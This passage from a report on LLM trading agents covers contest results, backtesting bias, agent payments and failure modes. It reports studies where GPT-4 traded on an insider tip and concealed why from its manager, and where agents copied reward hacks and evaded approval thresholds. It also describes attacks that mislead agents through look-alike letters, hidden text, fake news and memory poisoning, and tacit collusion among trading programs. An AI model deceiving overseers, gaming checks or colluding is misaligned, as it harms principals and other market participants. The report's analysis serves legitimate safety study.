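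The next season, 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that tracked large US technology shares and the Nasdaq index. Each model entered four parallel contests with $10,000 in each, for a total of $320,000 across all models. One contest was a baseline, one imposed strict limits on losses, one allowed much more borrowing, and one gave the models their rivals' balances and rankings. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined portfolio lost about a third of its value.

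Grok 4.20 did best, gaining about 35% in the contest in which models could see their rivals and 12% across all four contests. Grok made 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen, the previous season's winner, made 1,418 with the same prompt. If each trade had involved a tenth of the account and cost 0.1% of the amount traded, trading costs would have used up about 1.6% of Grok's starting money and about 14% of Qwen's. According to Sina, Nof1 found that small changes to a prompt's wording could greatly alter how often a model traded, how much it risked and whether it bet on rises or falls. A principal who rewrites one sentence of an agent's mandate may therefore noticeably change how it trades.

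HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a later experiment in which ten models each managed $100,000, trading currencies, precious metals and a US share index at live prices. The school does not specify whether the money was real. Six weeks after the experiment began in April 2026, returns ranged from a gain of nearly 10% for Qwen to a loss of 15% for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena's first season. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades and Grok made only about 200, but neither frequent trading nor greater risk reliably brought higher returns.

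The wider record is also poor. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 market contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, ThinkAdvisor reports. Looking only at the winners is misleading, because with enough entrants at least one usually does well by luck.

### Whether trading agents make money

The usual measure of trading performance is the Sharpe ratio, the return above what cash would have earned divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that beats cash by ten percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of ten points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would satisfy most investors. Yet if its returns followed a bell curve, it would still do worse than cash in about 42% of two-week periods. Distinguishing its skill from luck by the usual statistical standard would take about four years of results.

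Alpha Arena's seasons were therefore far too short to rank the models. The 32 results of season 1.5 are also less informative than 32 independent trials, because they came from the same eight models in the same two weeks. The results are better evidence of behaviour, such as excessive trading, than of skill. The models also date from 2025 and early 2026, so the contests do not show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

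Researchers would normally get a longer record from a backtest, which runs a strategy on historical data. But an LLM may have learned about the events in that data during training, a problem called look-ahead bias. Telling the model to forget them does not solve the problem. Ren and colleagues describe a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when reading company earnings calls from 2019, even after researchers told it to ignore later knowledge.

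The effect on apparent profits can be large. *Profit Mirage*, a study that Ren and colleagues review, found that the Sharpe ratios of LLM trading agents fell by 51 to 62% when the test data came from after the models' training. Some of the fall could reflect different market conditions in the later period.

Another study in the same review avoided that difficulty by training a model only on text published before each test period. The model's trades had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without that restriction. By this estimate, at least 54 to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. LLMs may therefore find real signals in financial text, even if backtests exaggerate them. To profit from those signals, an agent must still choose the size and timing of its trades and pay trading costs.

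Gaps in testing and reporting make published results on trading agents harder to trust. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested systems by letting them act in a real, historical or simulated market. Only 50 reported separating earlier data from later test data, and only 47 reported explicit trading costs. Both matter for an agent that trades often or remembers the past. The company Everesteer found a related problem when it tested agents that ranked futures contracts. In 26 of 28 runs, agents scored more than 0.2 higher on randomly chosen days than on a private test, according to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*. Testing in date order narrowed the gap.

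LLMs do better on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts and up to ten web searches, then asks them about corporate earnings. For the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. That result fits Azhang's view that the Alpha Arena models are good at research but weigh information poorly, so they mistime trades and get the sizes wrong.

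Contest agents also lack the private research and better trade execution available to large funds, and Moran expects the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, tracks AI trading bots and has seen none with a lasting edge. But a firm with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep it secret, because competitors could copy the strategy until it stopped working. Public results probably understate what the best private systems can do, though nobody outside those firms can measure by how much.

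### Shopping and payments

Breeden said in June 2026 that consumers and merchants had so far used shopping agents mainly for recommendations, while people still completed the purchase. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that last step. Breeden's examples of future requests include "refill my fridge" and "book my holiday". The agent would have to decide which brands to buy, or whether a cheap flight at five in the morning is acceptable.

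Some payment products already let an agent complete a purchase. Robinhood's Agentic Credit Card, announced together with its trading service, lets agents buy things without the customer approving each transaction. The customer can set a spending limit, require manual approval or cancel a virtual card immediately. Robinhood launched the card for customers who already held its Gold Card, so the initial market was small. An agent can use the card at many merchants, and in that respect it has more choice than it does with a trading account.

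Coinbase's x402 standard lets agents pay for data, computing power, images and other services, and people may never see these purchases. A trading agent could, for example, buy price data before deciding whether to place an order. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Coinbase also launched a connection between agents and wallets on Base, its own payment and trading network. The connection lets agents carry out transactions across different platforms. Coinbase for Agents did not support x402 at launch, but the company promised that it soon would.

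These launches show that unapproved payments are possible, but not that they are common. A payment agent can be useful without beating the market, as long as it buys the right thing at an acceptable price. No published results comparable to those from the trading contests show how often the agents in these products do so. Payment systems also need rules for how a customer consents to a series of purchases and who bears the loss from a wrong one.

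### How close agents are to trading alone

LLM agents can already devise and execute a trading strategy without help. Alpha Arena's models did so in 2025, but with $10,000 per contest and for less than three weeks at a time. Individuals can now try this through a broker, with as much money as the broker's funding limits allow. No available evidence shows that a large institution has given an LLM agent a substantial fund and an open-ended mandate without requiring approval of its trades, or that any agent has earned reliable profits under such a mandate. Azhang, whose company plans to sell tools for building trading agents, said in May 2026 that handing money to an LLM and letting it go is "not a thing yet".

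Brokers are moving faster than banks, perhaps partly because their terms make the customer responsible for what the agent does. Interactive Brokers went from requiring approval for every trade to offering trading without approval within about six months. Individual agents would gain autonomy even without better models if Scalable and Capital.com also dropped their approval requirements, or if brokers let agents borrow and sell short. Among banks and funds, the clearest sign of greater autonomy would be a growing share of orders that agents originate and send without approval, together with the amount of money behind those orders. Broad surveys of "agentic adoption" will not detect that change.

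Evidence that the agents trade skillfully will take longer to gather. According to Sina, Nof1 plans longer contests that compare its models with simple strategies, such as buying and holding, and give the models news and more time to reason. By late November 2026, the contest's second full season had not begun. Nof1 raised $15 million in May and intends to open a platform where ordinary users can build trading agents, but only after that season has validated its approach. The launch would show that Nof1 considers the agents ready. Several years of returns after costs, all earned after the models were trained, would be much stronger evidence that they can trade profitably.

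## How an agent's pursuit of its goal can go wrong

An agent can do harm while working competently towards the goal its principal set. The goal may leave out something important, or the agent may exceed its authority and hide why it acted. The agent may also act on false information or copy misconduct from other agents. Almost all the evidence on these failures comes from simulations and staged tests, some with models that are now old.

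### Goals that leave something out

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole UK financial system, warned that an agent pursuing profit could harm the market it trades in. Advanced trading models might learn that market stress increases their opportunities for profit, and then act to make stress more likely. During stress, an agent with plenty of cash can profit by buying cheaply from firms that have to sell.

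Suppose an agent earns 1 in a calm month and 4 in a stressed one, and the chance of stress is 5%. Its expected profit is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15. The agent then finds an action, such as selling heavily into a thin market, that costs 0.1 and raises the chance of stress to 10%. Its expected profit becomes 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.20. The action is profitable whenever it raises the chance of stress by more than about 3.3 percentage points. The agent's profit does not include other investors' losses. If a stressed month costs them 100, the action costs them 5 on average and raises the agent's expected profit by 0.05.

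An agent that learned only from its own trading would struggle to discover this. Monthly profits in the example vary so much that distinguishing 1.20 from 1.15 by the usual statistical standard would take about 1,900 months with the action and another 1,900 without it. But a system that trains in a simulated market can run through that many months quickly, and an LLM agent might work out the idea from text about past crises. The agent would also have to trade on a large enough scale to affect the chance of stress, and the agents in today's retail brokerage accounts probably don't.

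The committee presented its warning as a future scenario because autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be widely used in April 2025. It added that such behaviour might emerge without the human manager intending it or being aware of it, which matters for laws that depend on intent.

David Byrd produced a much smaller version of this in a simulation that Ren and colleagues review. A reinforcement-learning trader controlled an LLM that posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to manipulate another program that traded on the sentiment of the posts, which raised the trader's profit by about 50%. Misleading one such program is far easier than setting off a crisis, but in both cases the trader profits by making the market worse for others.

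A principal can add penalties and rules to the goal. In the numerical example, a fine of 5 would remove the incentive if the chance of detection were above 1% and the agent counted the fine as a loss. But rules help only with problems that somebody foresaw. In PortBench, a test of portfolio management in the same review, models that followed every rule still had large losses under stress.

### Exceeding authority and hiding the reason

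FINRA's 2026 oversight report warned of agents acting beyond the user's authority or intent. In a well-known 2023 experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had already observed this problem together with deception. They put GPT-4 in the role of a trading agent under pressure and gave it an insider tip, which is important non-public information that is illegal to trade on. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 used the tip in most runs and usually concealed the reason for the trade when reporting to its manager. Even with the strongest instruction against illegal trading, the rate of insider trading stayed slightly above zero.

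GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers designed the situation to elicit misconduct. The experiment shows that an LLM agent could break the law and conceal it without anyone asking it to, but not how often agents do so in ordinary use. Even a rate close to zero can matter to a large firm. If an instruction reduced violations to one in every 1,000 opportunities, agents that met 5,000 opportunities a year would still commit about five violations.

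More recent tests still find gaps between what agents say and what they do. ReguSim, a 2026 test in the same review, separately records what an agent says, which order it attempts and whether controls block that order. Agents could cite the rules and sound compliant while attempting orders that broke them. In one test in Alpha Arena, where models traded real money, one model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

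Gong, Samawi and Medda tested authority more directly, with 36 attacks that tried to make an agent accept unauthorised actions. An agent that acted directly accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. In a third design, the agent could only propose a trade, and ordinary software checked the proposal against the mandate and the required approvals. This design accepted none of the attacks and passed all eight legitimate requests. The researchers present these results as a test of the mechanism, not as an estimate of its performance in practice.

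The later tests pose different problems from the 2023 experiment, so they do not show whether newer models would trade on an insider tip less often than GPT-4 did. Like that experiment, however, they show that a rule in a prompt reduces violations but does not reliably prevent them.

### False information

An agent with a sound goal can still lose money if someone feeds it false information. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov tested how little false information this takes in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026). They built a trading algorithm that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of news headlines, and ran it on ten large US shares from February 2024 to April 2025. It started with $1 million and gained 19.22%. They then reran the same 14 months thousands of times, each time altering the headlines about one company on one day.

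One version of the attack replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. When the algorithm used FinBERT, a model specialised in financial text, it failed to match 99% of the altered headlines to the right company. The return over the 14 months fell by 3.67 percentage points on average, or $36,700. The other version hid the words "losses and layoffs" in the web page's code, where software would read them but people would not. This lowered the return by 3.18 points on average.

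One bad day could have such a lasting effect because it changed the algorithm's holdings, and therefore the money available for later trades. The result also depended heavily on luck. Replacing letters with look-alikes in headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 lowered the return by 17.7 points, while doing the same to headlines about Nvidia the next day raised it by 4.58 points.

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the test with other models. For the look-alike letters, the results included:

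| Model | Return without an attack | Days on which an attack had an effect | Average change in return, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 80% | 3.9 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 100% | 4.5 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 8% | 0.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 45% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 79% | 3.8 points |

OpenAI's o3 usually recognised the Cyrillic letters. But a firm that chose the model with the highest return when there was no attack would have picked FinLLaMA, one of the most vulnerable. The algorithm followed fixed steps, whereas an agent might notice something odd and look for a second source. A simple filter that changed the Cyrillic letters back stopped this attack every time, though an attacker could use other look-alike characters.

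Such a filter cannot catch a false story written in ordinary letters. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite genuine news about Bitcoin, for instance by changing a figure or reversing what a report implied for the price. The program kept the versions that stayed close to the original and that a detector classified as genuine. It favoured the kinds of change that had already influenced the trading agent, and it also altered the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence.

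In a simulation covering 60 trading days in 2023, 69% of the news items that the agent retrieved were fake. Of its 60 decisions, 16 (26.67%) differed from those it made with genuine news. When the agent also received a summary of price history, 11 (18.33%) differed. Some decisions might have differed even without the fake news, because in another experiment that Ren and colleagues review, frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96% of the time.

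The changed decisions did little financial damage. The agent gained 22.27% with the fake news and 23.50% without it. Three other methods of producing false news also changed its decisions, but the agent earned more with them than with genuine news. The test covered only sixty days of trading one asset, which is too little to show what such attacks would cost over time.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports a higher success rate for fabricated news, averaging 62% over 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 shares. The fabricated stories had the same marks of credibility as real news, so a filter that examines only the text cannot tell the two apart. A firm would have to verify where a story came from and limit how large a position the agent can take in response to it.

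An agent's freedom to choose its own steps and position sizes can make false news more dangerous. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave agents $5,000 each to trade about 100 US shares in a replay of one month's prices. An agent that chose its own steps gained 11.59% with genuine news but only 5.26% with coordinated fake stories. With the fake stories, it put up to 77% of its money into one share. An agent that followed fixed steps gained 5.83% with the fake stories and never put more than 19% into one share. The freer agent had taken similarly concentrated positions with genuine news, so its risk-taking was already a problem without the fake stories. The comparison covers only one month and leaves out trading costs.

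Brokers' connections to outside agents give attackers another way to manipulate those agents, because an agent relies on the tools it calls. Yan and colleagues replaced the server that supplied an agent's prices and news with one that began returning false data on a chosen date. The agent bought during a fake crash and sold everything the next day during a fake recovery.

### False beliefs that persist

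False information saved in an agent's memory can keep affecting the agent after the original story is gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a single malicious entry in an agent's memory can influence its behaviour for a long time. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit. Existing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, did not cover these attacks.

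Yan and colleagues tried a version of this on trading agents by regularly adding false transactions to the file where an agent looked up its holdings. The agent treated the transactions as its own history, and the effects carried over between sessions. In another test, they falsified what the agent was told about its positions and cash after each trade. According to Ren and colleagues, the agent lost 61% overall and at one point was 92% below its peak, and its risk controls failed to stop the losses.

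These attacks need access to the agent's records, which is much harder to get than a place in its news feed. The damage is also harder to repair, because deleting a fake headline does not remove the belief the agent formed from it, and the firm must still find the trades that relied on that belief. The problem grows if agents share beliefs. FinCon, a research system that Ren and colleagues describe, writes updated investment beliefs into several agents, so a false belief could reach agents that never saw the original story.

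### Misconduct that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

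Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without that sentence.

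Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not say whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, but 82% did if it said "accepted".

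Vaid offers two explanations, and the results fit both. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why it increased copying so much. The record also shows agents a method that works, so that would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

Cheating spread in some cases but not others. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

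The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for all of Anthropic's models, since another study Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

In these experiments, the same model, with the same rule against cheating, behaved very differently after seeing other agents' work. A firm that tests each trading agent alone could miss that change. Suppose an agent splits a large order to stay below the size at which a person must approve it, and a shared record marks the trades as successful. Other agents would then see a way to avoid approval and a sign that the firm accepts it.

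But programming tasks cannot show how often this would happen in trading. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating, whereas a trader can make money honestly. A test also gives its result immediately, while a trade's profit depends partly on luck and a penalty may come months later. Agents at rival firms normally see each other's prices and orders but not each other's working files, so the results apply more to agents inside one firm than to coordination between competitors.

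### How this differs from human misconduct

Human traders, too, trade on insider tips, lie to their managers and fall for hoaxes. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes the Farmland Partners case, in which people bet that the share price would fall and then released a fake report. People also break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, which is why Vaid expected agents to behave similarly. A flawed agent could therefore still be better than the trader it replaces. The experiments on false news and cheating did not put people through the same tests, so they cannot show whether agents or people would fail more often.

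Some of the agents' weaknesses have no close human equivalent. A person reading a headline would not see the hidden words that misled the trading algorithm. Many firms may also use the same model, whereas human traders think separately. The Bank of England warns that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

Fear of losing a job or going to prison may deter a human trader from breaking the law. An agent has no job or freedom to lose, so penalties must work through the people who build and use it, or through the goal they give it.

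A firm can test an agent far more thoroughly than it could test a person. It can put the same model through thousands of tempting or misleading situations before giving it any money, and block the kinds of orders that caused trouble. The results are useful only while the firm keeps using the model it tested.

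## How trading agents can hold back competition without an agreement

Vaid's agents learned to cheat from a shared record of their teammates' work. Rival trading firms don't share such records, but their agents see the same prices, and each agent's orders move those prices. Agents that keep meeting in one market might therefore learn to compete less without exchanging messages, at the expense of everyone who trades with them. Economists call this tacit collusion when the threat of punishment for competing harder sustains it. Simulated traders have repeatedly earned cartel-like profits, but in many of these simulations no trader was punishing another.

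### Why informed traders gain by trading less

Much of this research uses a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. An asset's value *v* is measured relative to what the public expects, so *v* = 1 means that the asset is worth 1 more than expected. Informed traders know *v*. Noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons such as needing cash, place a random order *u*. A market maker sees only the total order flow *y*, which is the informed orders plus *u*, and sets the price *p* = λ*y*, where λ is the price impact of each unit ordered. An informed trader orders *x* = β*v* and earns (*v* − *p*)*x*. The trader's intensity, β, is the amount it orders per unit of *v*.

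A trader who trades harder buys more of an underpriced asset but pushes the price towards *v*, which shrinks the profit on every unit, including a rival's units. Suppose two informed traders, A and B, are in the market, and the noise orders and the asset's value both have a standard deviation of 1. The noise averages out to zero, so A's average profit is (*v* − λ(*x*A + *x*B))*x*A. This is highest when *x*A = (*v* − λ*x*B) ÷ 2λ. If B reasons the same way, each orders *v* ÷ 3λ. A market maker that sets the price at its best estimate of *v* will then choose a λ of about 0.47, which makes each trader's intensity 0.71. This is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which neither trader can gain by changing only its own order.

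A cartel would instead choose the total order that maximises the two traders' joint profit, *v* ÷ 2λ, and split it. Each trader's intensity falls to 0.53. When *v* = 1 and λ stays at 0.47, the average results are:

| | A's order | B's order | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Cartel | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
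| A cheats on the cartel | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that the cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit. But A can earn even more by cheating, so a cartel needs a way to make cheating unprofitable. If B responds by competing in every later period, A gains 0.033 once and then loses about 0.029 per period. Cheating is then unprofitable if A values profit in the next period at more than about 53% of the same profit now.

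A market maker that noticed the smaller orders would adjust λ to about 0.50. The cartel would then earn only about 6% more than competing traders, and the extra money would come from the noise traders. B would also struggle to catch A cheating, because cheating raises the total order flow by 0.27 in this example, while noise routinely moves it by 1 in either direction.

### Two ways for Q-learning traders to reach the same profits

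In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in Kyle's model with Q-learning programs, which choose trades using a table of expected payoffs. They also added investors who buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, without considering what the price reveals. Pension funds hedging a risk or individuals following chart patterns might trade this way.

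In the main experiments, two programs chose among 15 order sizes. Each received the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not its rival's orders. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

When noise was low, the programs captured about three quarters of the gap between competitive and cartel profits, earning about 10% more than competitive traders. As noise increased, this share fell and then rose again because a different mechanism took over.

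With little noise, the last price shows roughly how much the informed traders ordered. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a modest price move and aggressively after a large one. When the researchers forced one program to place a bigger order for a single period, it profited at its rival's expense. In the next period, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. A large enough burst of noise orders set off the same reaction. The programs ignored a shock worth 0.25% of their typical order, but responded about equally strongly to shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

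Nothing in a Q-table represents a rival, although this pattern looks like a deliberate threat. Dou and colleagues trace it to the order in which the table fills up. While both programs are still experimenting at random, aggressive orders look better in every situation. As experimentation fades, both programs trade aggressively, prices move a lot, and the table records low profits for periods that follow a large price move. Aggressive trading after a modest move then looks worse, because it leads to those low-profit periods. Its entry in the table eventually drops below the entry for cautious trading, which the program has rarely updated. The program then switches to cautious trading and earns more, and the higher profits keep reinforcing that choice.

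With a lot of noise, the programs reach similar profits because they fail to learn. Suppose an aggressive order earns 1.2 on average and a cautious one earns 1.0. If bad luck lowers the aggressive order's entry to 0.9, the program stops choosing it, so the entry stays wrong. If good luck raises the entry to 1.5, the program keeps choosing the order, and further results soon bring the entry back towards 1.2. Because only the underestimates last, the programs most often discard aggressive orders, whose results vary the most. Dou and colleagues call this bias over-pruning. They nickname the low-noise mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

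The two mechanisms lead to different responses when one program is forced to deviate. In the noisy market, when one program was made to trade harder, its rival didn't change its trading, even though the rival lost money. Giving future profits more weight in the programs' decisions also increased the collusive gains when noise was low, but it had little effect when noise was high, because the programs there weren't responding to a threat of future punishment.

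For other investors, the results are similar either way. The market becomes less liquid, and prices carry less information about what assets are worth. In the simple Kyle example, a cartel facing a market maker that adjusts would raise price impact from 0.47 to 0.50. It would also halve the informativeness of prices, which Dou and colleagues measure as the variance of informed orders relative to noise, from 2 to 1. Who loses money depends on the setting. In the low-noise experiment, the two programs earned about 54 each, and the investors who ignored the information in the price lost all 108. In the high-noise experiment, the programs earned about the same, but noise traders lost 20 and the other investors lost 88.

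Punishment through prices worked only when noise was low and many investors ignored the information in the price. Where few did, as in Kyle's original market, informed traders had to trade cautiously to hide their information. The price then reflected mostly noise, and traders could infer little from it about a rival's orders, so only the learning bias still held back competition.

The programs also needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods of practice. If a period lasted one second, the shortest runs would take more than three years of US trading hours and the longest more than 8,000 years. Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a discussant's response that shares the paper's title, asks whether anyone trains trading algorithms for that long and notes that market conditions would change in the meantime. A firm can train faster in a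 simulator, as Royal Bank of Canada did with Aiden. But to learn this kind of collusion there, its program would need simulated rivals that respond as the real ones do.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, is more confident that the results carry over to real markets, because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, have no awareness of being in a laboratory. That removes one common worry about experiments, but not Yang's doubt about whether the simulated market resembles a real one.

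### Traders that plan a bubble

The programs in those experiments react to the last period's price. In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their traders a planning component, which lets a program predict how its current orders will affect later opportunities. The market also contained momentum traders, who buy because prices have been rising, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every mispricing.

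The planning programs Goldstein describes did not communicate with one another, but after good news about an asset they bought together and drove the price above the asset's true value, while momentum traders bought at the inflated price. The programs then sold their holdings together, and the price fell back. They could do the same in reverse after bad news.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two reasons why jointly inflating a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. First, the incentive to break the plan is strongest when it is about to pay off. If the asset is worth 102 and the bubble has reached 107, each program can profit by selling just before its partners. Second, if a program does not help at the start, no large bubble forms, so its partners have little profit to deny it as a punishment. The programs overcame both problems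 with a more elaborate version of the price triggers in the first paper.

Collusion makes a market somewhat less liquid and informative, and this behaviour also makes it less stable. It resembles the Bank of England's scenario of a model that learns to profit from stress, except that several traders produce the stress together. The programs settled on it when momentum trading was strong. Real momentum traders might stop chasing prices after a few such losses, and large investors might bet against the bubble. The simulation is therefore better evidence that planning programs can discover the scheme than that it would keep working.

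### LLM agents in a double auction

Unlike Q-learning programs, LLM agents are trained on text that discusses cartels, and they can communicate in ordinary language. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five selling agents and five buying agents. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, an agent could trade one lot, and a matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. The researchers treated $90 as the competitive price.

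The sellers could send messages to one another, but the prompt did not suggest using them to fix prices. In some sessions the researchers removed messaging. In others, sellers received a message, purportedly from the chief executive, warning that management was tracking their average sale price and would decommission them if margins were unhealthy. Another version added an overseer that read the sellers' messages, and sellers were warned that colluders would lose their trading licence. If the overseer found serious collusion, it cut all later messages to five characters. The agents in these sessions used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

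| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their prices grew more alike over the session. They did not earn more. Their total profit was $451, compared with $613 for sellers who could not exchange messages, but profits varied so much between sessions that the difference could be chance. The sellers with messages held out for prices that buyers often refused. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they made roughly 43 of a possible 150 sales per session, compared with about 79 for those without messages.

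Oversight lowered prices, but made almost no difference once the sellers were also under pressure to keep margins up. A firm that threatens its agent over poor results could therefore undo much of what a supervisor's warning achieves. The experiment does not show that the pressured sellers were colluding, though. Management had told each seller it was tracking their sale prices, so a seller acting alone to satisfy management would also have asked for higher prices.

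Prices also depended on which model the sellers used. In separate sessions, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which compromised more readily with buyers. Mixed groups traded at $89.37 and had the highest average profit, so mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Both models date from early 2025.

A price above the $90 benchmark also doesn't prove that sellers are colluding. With five buyers willing to pay up to $100 and five sellers willing to accept $80, everybody could trade at any price in between, so a price of $93 might come from a seller cartel or merely from sellers that bargain well. The researchers also had another LLM score the sellers' written reasoning for coordination, but that reasoning may not show what caused an action. To tell a cartel from hard bargaining, they would have to see what happens when one seller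 undercuts the others.

### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu designed an audit to answer that question. They pause a running market, copy it, and force one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, for instance by cutting its price 10%. Both markets then continue from the same histories and notes, with the same future random draws, so with most of the models any later difference comes from the deviation. Suppose two firms charge 1.81, and the audit cuts one firm's price to 1.63 in the copy. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full.

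Even without collusion, a firm in the pricing market that cares only about its current profit matches between 29% and 44% of a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it is larger than that and makes the deviation unprofitable. In the Kyle market, the baseline is no response. They first confirmed that the audit detects agents known to punish, including LLMs instructed to punish and Q-learning programs in the pricing market, which cut their prices by 1.3 times the original cut.

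The audit supports the over-pruning explanation for trading. Q-learning traders in the Kyle market reduced their trading intensity 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, yet when one of them deviated, no rival reacted and the deviation was profitable. Programs designed to maximize only current-period profit traded even less, although future punishment could not have deterred them. With low noise, Tran and Yu found some response to deviations, but too little to make them unprofitable. These results do not contradict those of Dou and colleagues, whose price-trigger punishment depended on investors who ignore the information in prices. Tran and Yu's market has no such investors.

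Tran and Yu then tested 13 LLMs that had instructions but no further training for these markets. None of them punished a deviation unless told to. Many had a fixed habit that happened to look collusive in some conditions. For example, two Qwen3-8B agents always ordered a little less than *v*, however much noise trading there was to absorb their orders. Competitive traders order more when there is more noise trading, so a fixed order looks more restrained as noise trading increases.

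If each of two traders orders *bv* whatever the noise, their collusion index is 4 × (1 − √2 × *b* ÷ *s*), where *s* is the volume of noise trading relative to the variation in the asset's value. The index is 0 for competition and 1 for a cartel, and a negative figure means trading harder than competitors would. With *b* = 0.88, the formula comes close to what the agents did:

| Noise trading (*s*) | Index predicted by a fixed rule | Index of the Qwen3-8B agents |
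|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.0 | −5.10 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.16 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +1.37 |

The agents behaved almost identically in the first and last markets, but a researcher would report reckless competition from the first alone and a cartel from the last alone. If the cartel were an equilibrium, the index would be the same in all three rows, because changing the volume of noise only changes the unit in which traders measure their orders.

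A wrong guess about the rival can have the same effect. If a trader in the two-trader example expects its rival to order as much as a lone trader would (1.06*v*), its own best order is 0.53*v*, which is the cartel amount, even though the trader is only trying to maximise its own profit.

Fixed rules were common in the pricing market too. When Tran and Yu multiplied every price by ten, as if the currency had changed, six of seven prompted agents moved to a different point between competition and monopoly. They seem to have anchored on the specific numbers they were shown. GPT-5.2 was the exception among the nine pricing agents tested, matching a 10% price cut in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Several other models wrote about price wars but never started one.

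Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders exchange messages, and this did not produce enforcement either. The traders used most of their messages to propose acting together, but none threatened another or responded when another deviated. This is some reason for caution about the auction experiments, where messages also increased talk of coordination but not profit.

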